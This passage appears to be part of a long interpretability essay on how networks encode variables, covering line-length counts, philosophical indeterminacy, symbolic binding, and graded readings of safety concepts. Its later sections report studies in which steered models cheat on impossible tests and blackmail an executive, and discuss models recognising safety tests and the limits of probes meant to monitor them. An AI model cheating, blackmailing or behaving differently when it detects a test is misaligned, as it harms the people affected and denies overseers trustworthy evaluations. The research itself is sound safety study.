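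Modell and colleagues need to assume that similarity between nearby vectors depends on the distance between values in order to choose between the candidate variables. This assumption counts against the plain year in GPT-2, but it leaves more than one candidate. Two dates are equally far apart whether they are given as years or as numbers of years before 2019, so distance can't separate "released in 1984" from "35 years old in 2019". The good fit of log(2019 − year) doesn't single out 2019 either, because its correlation with log(2030 − year) is above 0.99 over the century.

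The distance between values also has to come from outside the network. If we defined the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them, the theorem about path lengths would hold for any curve by definition. Modell and colleagues therefore propose a distance by hand and test it. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't scale, and that for something like emotion it is hard to know where to start.

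We could instead ask which function of the variable a later layer can read most easily. By that standard, Modell's probe of release dates in Llama 2-7b supports the plain year. For places in the United States, however, the probe best predicted a function that was neither latitude nor longitude, so this standard can lead us to a variable that has no name.

### Variables that agree on the data

If every line in a data set is 60 characters wide, a line with 30 characters so far is half full and has 30 characters remaining. The count, the fraction filled and the space remaining then determine one another, and linear probes for all three will do equally well. Unlike a year and its logarithm, though, these variables no longer determine one another when line width varies.

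| Line | Width | Characters so far | Fraction filled | Characters remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 30 |
| B | 120 | 30 | 0.25 | 90 |
| C | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 0.67 | 30 |

Line A shares only its count with line B, only its fraction with line C, and only its space remaining with line D. If the part of the activation under study is the same in A and B but different in C and D, it encodes the count. Copying that part from A into B should then leave the model's prediction unchanged.

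Testing for other candidate variables requires different inputs. To separate characters from tokens, a researcher could compare 30 characters made of five long tokens with 30 characters made of ten short ones. Gurnee and colleagues also mention the stranger possibility that a model might infer that a document originally used a font with letters of unequal width, and track line length in pixels. A researcher could test this by comparing lines full of "i" with lines full of "m" that have the same number of characters.

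A researcher who varies the line width can still misidentify the encoded variable by trying only one probe. Suppose a network encodes the count perfectly and nothing else, and the data contain widths from 15 to 150 in steps of five, all equally common, with positions spread evenly along each line. A linear probe for the fraction filled would still reach an R² of about 0.51, because lines with more characters so far tend to be fuller. A researcher who tried only that probe might conclude that the network represents the fraction, but noisily.

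Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem when they first tried to study Claude 3.5 Haiku without dictionary features. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They hadn't known to separate the count from the width, and they hadn't expected the model to represent the width only at newlines.

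A label can also be too coarse. One family of features in the same model responds to how much space was left when a line ended, though its members look like plain newline detectors. This helps the model predict the next word. If a line stopped nine characters early, the next word is probably at least nine characters long, or it would have fitted.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Tiblias and colleagues turned the choice of label into a contest in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They gave language models short stories about three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a question about who came first. For each candidate shape, they worked out how far apart the labels should be, placed the labels in three dimensions to match, and fitted a linear map from activations to those places. They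 then measured the error on activations left out of the fit:

S = Σ(distance after mapping − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)².

The table gives −log S for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so higher values are better. The last column comes from stories with a question about who did something in a warm or a cold month.

| Candidate shape | Calendar dates | Events from 1900 to 2000 | Warm or cold month |
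|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.81 | 6.31 |
| Line, logarithmic spacing | 1.23 | 1.74 | 6.31 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 1.99 | 6.31 |
| Semicircle, logarithmic spacing | 1.96 | 1.92 | 6.31 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 1.71 | 0.00 |
| Discrete circle | 2.21 | 1.78 | 6.31 |
| Separate clusters | 0.46 | 0.58 | 6.31 |

A circle fits the dates best, but a semicircle fits almost as well, even though it puts 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends. Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times and found a statistically reliable best fit for every task except the one about warm and cold months. A reliable difference can still be small, so the second-best shape may also describe the data well.

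When months are labeled only as warm or cold, six of the seven shapes tie exactly. Two labels give only one distance to match, so any shape that keeps them apart will fit. The circle fails, apparently because the labels are 0 and 1, which fall at the same point on it. A seemingly perfect fit to a yes-or-no variable is therefore not evidence for any particular shape.

The scores reflect something in the activations, since shuffling the dates roughly halved the circle's score. Adding noise to the subspace the method found also made the model's answers worse, while the same noise in a small random subspace had no detectable effect. But noise disrupts the subspace whatever shape it contains, so we can't use this experiment to distinguish between the candidates.

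The choice of examples can also favour a label. A line with logarithmic spacing did best for durations and for how often something happens. But the examples ran from days through weeks and months to years, which is already a roughly logarithmic series, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that this may have produced the result. They also consider that a model may hold several equally valid shapes and select among them by task.

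### Rabbits, flies and character counts

Philosophers have met both difficulties when trying to explain what words and brain states mean. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because all three are present whenever any one is. Quine later argued that we can swap what every word in a language refers to for something else and adjust the rest of the interpretation so that the same sentences remain true.

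Relabelling a curve works the same way. An attention head that responds to the line width minus the character count can also be described as responding to eᵛ − eᵘ, where u is the logarithm of the count and v is the logarithm of the width. The second description is clumsier, but it makes the same predictions.

The frog that snaps at flies illustrates the other difficulty. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) lists three things that the internal state that triggers the snap might represent: a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Where frogs live, these usually occur together. Karen Neander pointed out that the candidates form a series, because the frog tracks small dark things to catch flies, and catches flies to eat. Claude's character count involves a similar series. Its early layers add up token lengths to estimate the number of characters,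 and estimate that number to place line breaks.

Inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose disrupts the count. The state may represent the number of characters since the last newline, in which case it is wrong after "@@". Or it may represent the number of characters since the last newline or "@@", in which case it is right. This is Fodor's disjunction problem.

### History, use and naturalness

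One reply is that a state represents whatever selection shaped it to track. A pellet from an air gun can trigger the frog's snap, but catching pellets never helped frogs survive, so the frog's state doesn't represent pellets. If training counts as selection, the same reply applies to Claude's count. Restarting the count at "@@" probably improved predictions in records of code changes but not in ordinary prose, so on this account the count in the altered prose is a mistake.

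History is less helpful when two properties always occurred together. Artiga (2011) writes in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that the most common answer to this problem relies on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Elliott Sober. In Sober's example, a toy lets only the smallest balls fall through its holes, and the smallest balls are all green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. We could confirm this by painting some large balls green. Researchers can run a similar test on a small network by retraining it on altered text, which is an advantage over studying frogs.

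But if every line in the original training text had been 60 characters long, the count and the fraction filled would have predicted every line break equally well. Each update to the weights depends on the text and the network's predictions, not on how we describe what it learns, so its training history would give us no reason to say that it encodes one variable rather than the other.

Another reply is that how a network uses a curve determines which variable the curve encodes, and interventions make this test easy to apply. Looking at use can reveal an unexpected variable, as when Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. It also suggests that Claude's count isn't the fraction of the line filled, because a network that already represented that fraction wouldn't need to compare it with the line width.

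If use determines what a state represents, it is hard to decide how much of a successful outcome to include. Neander's example is a male hoverfly chasing a female. The chase leads to offspring only if the female is fertile and survives to lay eggs, but it seems wrong to say that the male's visual state represents all that. Likewise, a line-break prediction succeeds only if the writer doesn't end the paragraph early, but that isn't part of the character count. Neander preferred to say that simple states represent what the system detects. Critics reply that the frog's state would then represent the pattern of light on its eye, and a language model's state might represent only token numbers.

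A third reply, which David Lewis developed in the 1980s, is that some properties are more natural than others, and that a good interpretation favours them. This would rule out gerrymandered variables, such as one that equals the character count on weekdays and the word count at weekends. It doesn't help much in choosing between the year and the number of years elapsed, because both are natural. Networks may also find different variables natural than people do, as the unnamed function of location in Llama 2-7b suggests. Simplicity is a more practical standard. "Width minus count" is a simpler rule than eᵛ − eᵘ, which is a reason to describe the attention head using the count rather than its logarithm.

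### Whether anything is left to settle

A sceptic could answer that simplicity matters to researchers, not to the network. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that no theory based on information or biological function can pick out contents as precise as we usually assume. The sceptic would conclude that, beyond which inputs produce a state and what every later layer would do with it, no fact makes the state about the year rather than its logarithm, and that we choose whichever label is more useful.

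Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that such a position is stable. It may collapse into one of its rivals, such as the view that there are no contents or the view that natural facts fix them. For the character count, the problem arises when we ask why "characters so far" is a useful label. If it is useful because the state tracks characters, then natural facts seem to fix the content after all. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees that existing theories fail to fix a single content but argues that a theory based on explanation can.

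Bergman takes a position between these: contents are real, but some are indeterminate, much as there may be no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Rival theorists disagree about what the frog's signal represents, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. That argument is not strong by itself, since people also disagree about hard questions that do have answers. Bergman adds that contents can become determinate when a state is used in inference, so a count that later layers compare with a width may have a more definite content than the frog's signal to snap.

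The deflationary answer is convincing for the year and its logarithm, because no possible input or intervention would separate them except by showing which steps later layers treat as equal. It is less convincing for variables that merely agree on the examples so far. How a network would respond to a 120-character line is a fact about it before anyone runs the test. If a network trained only on 60-character lines still tried to break lines after 60 characters in a document with 120-character lines, a theory based on history would imply that its state never had a definite content. But anyone predicting where the network will break the next line should treat the state as a count.

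## Whether an encoded value is a variable in the symbolic sense

A network whose state encodes the day of the week may still not have a variable in a programmer's sense. A calendar program might define a type, weekday, with seven allowed values, and then create two variables of that type, one for the day of Ann's meeting and one for Bob's. The program can assign any day to either variable, replace it later, or check whether both hold the same day, and the instruction for checking doesn't mention any particular day. A ring of weekdays resembles the type because it supplies the range of values, and perhaps their order, but it doesn't record whose meeting is on Monday.

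### Why some philosophers demanded slots

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain thought unless they had this kind of structure. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and argued that it arises because both thoughts contain the same parts in different positions. The mind can also infer P from "P and Q", whatever P and Q are, because the inference depends only on the positions.

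The networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind lacked positions, such as subject and object. If one unit stands for John, one for loving and one for Mary, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate the same three units. A designer could give each whole sentence its own unit, but then a network might have the unit for one sentence without the unit for the other, and it would be a coincidence that people who understand one sentence also understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if the designer adds real positions, the network is just a way of building a symbol system, as a chip is a way of running a program.

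Gary Marcus, a psychologist, made a narrower argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) about operations that apply to every value of a variable. Suppose we train a network to copy binary numbers, using one unit per digit and only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it typically outputs 1110. The connections to each output unit learn separately, and those for the last digit were only trained to produce 0. A person would copy the whole number, because "the output is the input" holds for any input. Marcus accepted that some networks do operate on variables. For example, if a single unit stores the whole number as its activity level, a connection of strength 1 copies any number.

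### Two meetings on one circle

Suppose Ann's meeting is on Monday and Bob's is on Thursday, and a network adds both days at one token position. Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and Thursday is at 154.3 degrees, so the sum is

(1, 0) + (−0.901, 0.434) = (0.099, 0.434).

This point is 0.445 from the centre at 77.1 degrees, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. A weak Tuesday plus a weak Wednesday would fall at the same point. Even a reader that could identify both days could not tell whose meeting is on which day, because swapping the days gives the same sum.

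If we add a label for each person, we still can't tell which day belongs to whom, because the sum of Ann, Monday, Bob and Thursday is the same either way. Seven perpendicular day directions would let us read off both days, but we still couldn't match them to people.

### Multiplying a value by its role

Paul Smolensky's answer, published in full in 1990, was to multiply each value by a vector for its role before adding. The result is a tensor product representation. Let Ann's role be (0.8, 0.6) and Bob's (−0.6, 0.8), which are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying each entry of a day by each entry of a role gives four numbers, which we can write as two rows, one for each entry of the day:

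| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Monday × Ann | 0.80, 0.60 | 0, 0 |
| Thursday × Bob | 0.54, −0.72 | −0.26, 0.35 |
| Sum | 1.34, −0.12 | −0.26, 0.35 |

To find Ann's day, we multiply each row of the sum by Ann's role and add:

0.8 × 1.34 + 0.6 × (−0.12) = 1.00
0.8 × (−0.26) + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.00.

The answer, (1, 0), is Monday. Using Bob's role instead gives (−0.90, 0.44), which is Thursday apart from rounding. If the two people swap days, the sum becomes (−1.32, 0.26) and (0.35, 0.26), so the network can now represent the difference between the two assignments.

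Reading is exact here because the roles are perpendicular. If their cosine were 0.3, reading Ann's day would give Monday plus 0.3 times Thursday, which is at about 10 degrees and still closest to Monday. The method also takes up space, since a value with 100 entries and a role with 50 make 5,000 products.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a related method that multiplies each item by a matrix specific to its position and then adds the results. They warn that an SAE trained on the sums would find what they call echo features, such as one direction for Monday in Ann's position and another for Monday in Bob's. A researcher might count these as two unrelated properties, although the network has one set of days and a rule for placing them.

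Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a tensor product doesn't actually contain its parts. You can't write "John loves Mary" without writing "John", but a network can hold the sum without holding Monday or Ann's role anywhere. They concluded that such parts can't cause anything. We can test this claim with interventions that change one supposed part, checking whether the network responds as if only that part had changed.

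### Tags on separate tokens

Transformers can also keep values apart because they store an activation for every token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds one tag to the vectors for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand, and that when asked about Bob, it retrieves the country with the matching tag. Addition is enough here because France and Thailand are at different tokens, so the model never has to recover both from one sum.

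They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the countries' tags. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, as expected if the model now placed Bob in France. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Tags also carried over between tasks. On three-pair questions about capitals, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags and 33 per cent for guessing.

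These tags function partly like slots, since the same tag works with different contents. But they are less distinct than a computer's memory addresses. When Feng and Steinhardt placed two tags close together, the model confused the pairs and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

### Longer lists

Lists of two or three pairs are an easy test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. They used sets of two prompts designed to distinguish three ways of finding an answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They then copied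 the final token's activation from the second prompt into the first. If that activation holds a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first prompt. If it holds the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly at the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

The models used all three mechanisms. Position controlled the answer near the start and end of a long list, but explained only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle. There, the position signal spread over neighbouring groups and the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula combining all three reached 95 per cent agreement with the models' predictions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used a different method and found the same weakness in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, where position was reliable for the first three and the last of ten groups.

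A variable in a program works equally well wherever it is declared, so this dependence on position counts against calling the mechanism symbolic. But the models also look up some answers by name, which is how a program finds a variable.

A model can also store a pairing and fail to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list of eight names paired with tasks, followed by 64 random tokens, and asked for one name's task. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its activations found the right task about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight. In a similar test on eight models, moving the activation towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average, so some of the stored pairings were usable.

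The result also depends on which part of the activation researchers examine. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models represent who did what to whom, as when a doctor treats someone. Probes recovered this almost perfectly from the full activation. But in a small subspace that other researchers had found easy to translate into words, probes did worse than in a random subspace of the same size. A list of the concepts in that small subspace could therefore correctly include the doctor and the treatment but omit who treated whom.

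### Many pairs in one activation

Tags on separate tokens don't explain how a model stores several pairs in a single activation, where adding tags would fail. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested Smolensky's proposal for this case. They fitted vectors for words and roles, multiplied and added them as above, and applied a linear map to give the result the same number of dimensions as a real activation. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the activations for the variable parts of the input with the resulting vectors at every layer. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points when they used roles suited to the task.

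McCoy and colleagues also edited individual parts. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then treated the economists as polite. Edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average across 31 types of edit was 90 per cent. This is good evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin, since changing one supposed part has the predicted effect. However, role edits worked much less well when they changed only the token for the word itself, so the model spreads information about structure over several tokens.

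McCoy and colleagues tested whether "polite economists" and "polite tourists" are just two features, as a defender of the property view could say. They left some combinations of word and role out of the fitting, then used the formula to predict their vectors. If every combination had its own unrelated direction, the formula would match the missing words to the missing roles correctly only by chance, or one time in six with three missing combinations. It did substantially better than chance on all of GPT-OSS's tasks except arithmetic.

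The exception makes it harder to apply the result to numbers or weekdays. McCoy and colleagues also treated every word and digit as a separate item, so they did not test whether a model multiplies a point on a curve by a role. If a model did this for the days of Ann's and Bob's meetings, we would expect two copies of the weekday ring in different planes, one for each person.

The missing combinations were new to the formula, but the model may already have been trained on them. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. So a network can store familiar pairs of values and slots by a rule and still be unable to put every value into every slot.

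### Rules that apply to any value

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested when networks learn a rule that doesn't depend on the particular words it is applied to. They trained networks to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. After an example such as "cup tree tree", the network is given two new words and must repeat the second. At the example's third word, they subtracted the average activation for its role, A or B, and added the average for the other role. If the network represents the role separately from the word, its answer in this example should switch to the first new word.

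Transformers trained on 50 different words never switched, those trained on 100 switched 5 per cent of the time, and those trained on 500 or more nearly always did. The 100-word networks could still solve new examples of the task, and training them on ten rules instead of two raised their switching rate to 95 per cent. Li and Webb also trained some networks on words that each appeared in only one role, then tested them with the roles reversed. Only those with a larger vocabulary succeeded. Even simple networks without attention, the kind Marcus criticised, learned to switch. But the test used words from training in new roles, which is easier than handling a value that was not in the network's training data.

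Variables in programs can also refer to other variables. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs with assignments such as a is 5, b is a, and c is b. The model first guessed numbers at random, then favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow chains up to four steps long. Programs can reassign variables too. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how a model updates the contents of labelled boxes, but only for a single swap.

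Llama-3.1-8B's addition is the best example of an operation on a variable that can take many values. The same neurons add 8 and 6 whether the 8 comes from a numeral, August or eight o'clock. The next step, converting the sum back to a month, weekday or hour, is much less general. The table gives the accuracy Feucht and colleagues reported by the size of the sum, where a cycle is 12 months, 7 days or 24 hours.

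| Task | Within one cycle | Between one and two | Between two and three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

People also make more mistakes with larger numbers, and nobody concludes that they lack variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn could similarly say that limited memory hides a general rule in the model. But when Feucht and colleagues asked the model directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, in the same range, it did worse than on the calendar questions. A rule that took the length of the cycle as an input should do equally well on both. The model may have misread the unfamiliar notation, but it seems more likely to have learned separate conversions for months, weekdays and hours.

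McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. Almost any result between perfect performance and complete failure would fit that description, so it needs a specific account of where networks fall short. Known weak points in language models include the middle of long lists, values in roles where they have never appeared, and sums that run past the end of a cycle.

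## Graded and yes-or-no readings of safety-relevant concepts

Researchers know in advance that there are seven weekdays, but not how many values a network has for honesty, fear, a liking for power, or the recognition that a prompt is a test. The network might represent each concept with two states, present and absent, with a scale between them, or with several different states that people call by one name.

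The usual method of reading safety-relevant concepts can't show whether a network represents them as graded or yes-or-no. Researchers average the activations over examples that have the property, subtract the average over examples that lack it, and project new activations onto the difference. The projection can take any value, so the score comes out graded even if the network has only two states for the concept.

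### What a score of 0.6 could mean

Suppose an insurance company uses a probe to flag false statements by its chatbot. Clearly true statements score about 0, clearly false ones score about 1, and one answer scores 0.6.

The score might measure degree. The chatbot wrote that a policy covers all water damage, but the policy excludes floods, so the answer is partly wrong and the company should reword it.

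The score might instead measure the network's confidence that the answer is false. On this reading, the chatbot's claim that the policy began on 3 May is either true or false, and the network represents it as slightly more likely to be false than true. The company should then look up the date.

Or the score might measure how prominent the idea of falsehood is in the context. The customer asked how insurers spot false claims, and the chatbot explained it correctly, so the company should do nothing.

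With a threshold of 0.5, the company would block all three answers, and with a threshold of 0.7 it would send all three. A threshold of 0.5 also treats 0.51 the same as 0.99, and it misses any change that doesn't cross it. *Value Leakage* (2026) rates how strongly a model seems to recognise a test on a scale from 1 to 7, and counts 4 or more as awareness. If a new version of a model went from 1 to 3, that count would not change.

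Some scores measure none of these things. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) assumes that the model represents truth as a yes-or-no feature, and lets the probe return either a label or a probability. A probability of 0.6 may then mean only that the probe has trouble telling two definite states apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) has a model answer up to 20 closed questions about whether a conversation came from a test. It reports the share of answers that indicate a test, so a score of 0.6 on all 20 questions means that 12 answers did.

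### Truth and confidence

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones, and found that these directions can shift when a statement contains a negation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites later work suggesting that the directions can also pick up quirks of a data set. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the 2023 probes with classifiers that see only a statement's wording. When trained on sentences about which number is larger and tested on sentences about which is smaller, the wording classifier misclassified every sentence. The probes classified 7 per cent correctly in Llama-2-13B and 55 per cent in Llama-2-70B. The larger model's probe therefore used more than wording, but applying its cut-off to the new sentences was little better than guessing.

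*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. A single axis from false to true could place both a claim the model is unsure about and a claim about a town that doesn't exist in the middle. The study also measures the stability of each belief, which the probability of "true" only partly predicts. The remaining differences between statements follow a similar pattern across four families of models, which we wouldn't expect if they were only noise in the probes. But the three classes are built into the probe, so they don't show that the network has three states.

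For plain facts, this evidence fits a network that represents a small set of states with varying confidence. These studies don't label statements by how wrong they are, so they don't show how networks represent statements that are roughly true. Confidence looks more like a scale, at least for numbers. When Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers, its activations changed smoothly with the spread of the numbers.

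### Emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text.

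They then tested the resulting vectors on prompts in which only a number changed, such as the dose of a painkiller. In one prompt, the user feels great after taking the drug and asks for more. In late layers, the score for "terrified" was higher at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The user expresses no fear, so the score must measure something else, which could be how dangerous the dose is, how confident the model is that it is dangerous, or how much fear matters for the reply.

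Sofroniew and colleagues favour something close to the last reading. They found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and found no lasting record of a character's mood. Scores at the end of a user's message barely correlated with scores just before the reply (r = 0.11), and the later scores predicted the emotion in the reply much better. They also trained a classifier to detect emotions that a character hides or has no occasion to express. It did well on held-out dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. A low "desperate" score halfway through a conversation therefore doesn't show that the character has calmed down.

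Steering had graded effects. Sofroniew and colleagues tested the model on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector, scaled to a tenth of a typical activation's length, and about 70 per cent of the time when they added it at the same strength. However, the average rate would also rise gradually if each task switched abruptly from honest work to cheating at a different strength.

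In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive over an affair, adding the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate only up to a strength of 0.025. At higher strengths the rate fell, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Someone who counted only blackmail would wrongly conclude that strong anger has less effect than mild anger.

Psychologists often place emotions around a circle using two scales, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). In Claude, the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two open models and found peak correlations for valence of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. For arousal, both models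 exceeded 0.4 when the stories used in the analysis were written by Gemma, but reached no more than 0.21 when they were written by Apertus. In Gemma, the correlation with valence peaked in the first half of the network and then collapsed, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little, so a score that tracks valence at one layer may not track it a few layers later.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for the circle directly. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts, asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and fitted two axes to those ratings. The vectors formed a loose ring, with distances from the centre that typically varied by about a quarter of the average in Llama-3.1-8B and by over a third in Qwen3-14B. On 44,728 English words, the valence axis in Llama correlated with human ratings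 at 0.71, but the arousal axis at only 0.23.

The steering results are stronger evidence of a scale than the ring is. On 130 neutral prompts, pushing activations towards pleasantness raised the valence of the text by up to 0.75 on a five-point scale, and pushing the other way lowered it by up to 0.73, with gradual change in between. Among these concepts, valence has the best support as a scale. The evidence for arousal is weaker, and it is still unclear whether the network represents a particular emotion, such as desperation, as graded or yes-or-no.

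### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Counting how often models mention a test isn't enough to detect this recognition, so researchers have turned to probes. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5 per cent against 12.5), but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3 per cent against 11.0).

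*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, but these checks don't cover prompt format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. After a model rewrote chat requests in benchmark format, the probe classed 94.5 per cent of them as tests. It also missed every test prompt in conversational form. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of prompt type and format, misclassified 7.2 per cent of the rewritten chat requests and caught every conversational test. But the conversational tests were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

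If test recognition depended on a single quantity, different measures of test recognition should rise and fall together. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 open models on measures such as identifying test transcripts and changing behaviour when a prompt mentions grading. Only one of 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant.

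The measures also disagree on individual prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models. But the probe's score barely predicted whether a response would mention a test, and in four of the models a random direction predicted this better. Steering did increase such mentions, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. An average of 1.5 could mean that every response hints at a test, which would suggest a graded concept, or that half the responses score 3 and the other half 0, which would suggest a yes-or-no one.

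In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in words. The symbol's presence or absence labels each prompt. The symbol appeared on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 per cent of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. When the system prompt described the interaction as a test, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3 per cent.

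The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like one from an exam, but not on prompts where the model had remarked on an intention to test its behaviour. These seem to be different states, and a safety team would care more about the second.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten probes they had built on the original model. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four data sets (0.5 is chance), but it scored near 0.5 on the two designed for studying test recognition. Overall, this research favours several distinct states, but it doesn't show whether each one is yes-or-no or graded. The § symbol can't settle this because it is either present or absent.

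### Character traits

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors applied the difference of averages to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers can then monitor the trait by projecting activations onto the vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector. Because the method compares only two groups, it assumes, without testing, that the trait comes in degrees. Other researchers have since extracted a separate vector for each pole of five standard personality dimensions. If a dimension such as extraversion is a single scale, its two vectors should point in nearly opposite directions.

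Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, question whether a trait has a single direction. Their method applies a transformation that takes account of products of two or three entries of an activation, moves every activation in the same direction in the transformed space, and converts the result back. In the original space, the direction of the move therefore depends on where the activation started. The table compares this method with adding a fixed vector, showing the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the model chooses the answer that shows the trait. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction from people.

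| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B: fixed | Llama-3.2-1B: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: fixed | Phi-3.5-mini: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

The fixed vector raised the rudeness ratings of Llama's freely written responses by 85.7 points out of 100, while the curved method raised them by only 26.1. In Phi, the curved method did better.

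To see why directions might vary, Raval and colleagues divided Llama's activations for one side of the corrigibility data into clusters and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors fell into groups well away from the overall vector, so a score of 0.6 along the overall vector could correspond to different states in different clusters. The clusters might reflect several kinds of corrigibility, or one kind across several topics, such as shutdown and retraining. Sorting them by topic would help to decide which. Raval and colleagues report similar trends for the other traits, but their main example, corrigibility in Llama, is also the only case in the table where the fixed vector did better.

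They also argue, less convincingly, that activation space is curved because distances along a learned surface differ from straight-line distances on a compressed map of it. Every distance would also differ, by a factor of three, if the map showed a flat space at a third of its real size.

A simple switch with one direction therefore looks unlikely for traits, or at least for corrigibility. Researchers would need examples that show a trait to a known degree to tell whether the model represents it as a scale or as several states, but these multiple-choice data sets contain only answers that match the trait and answers that don't.

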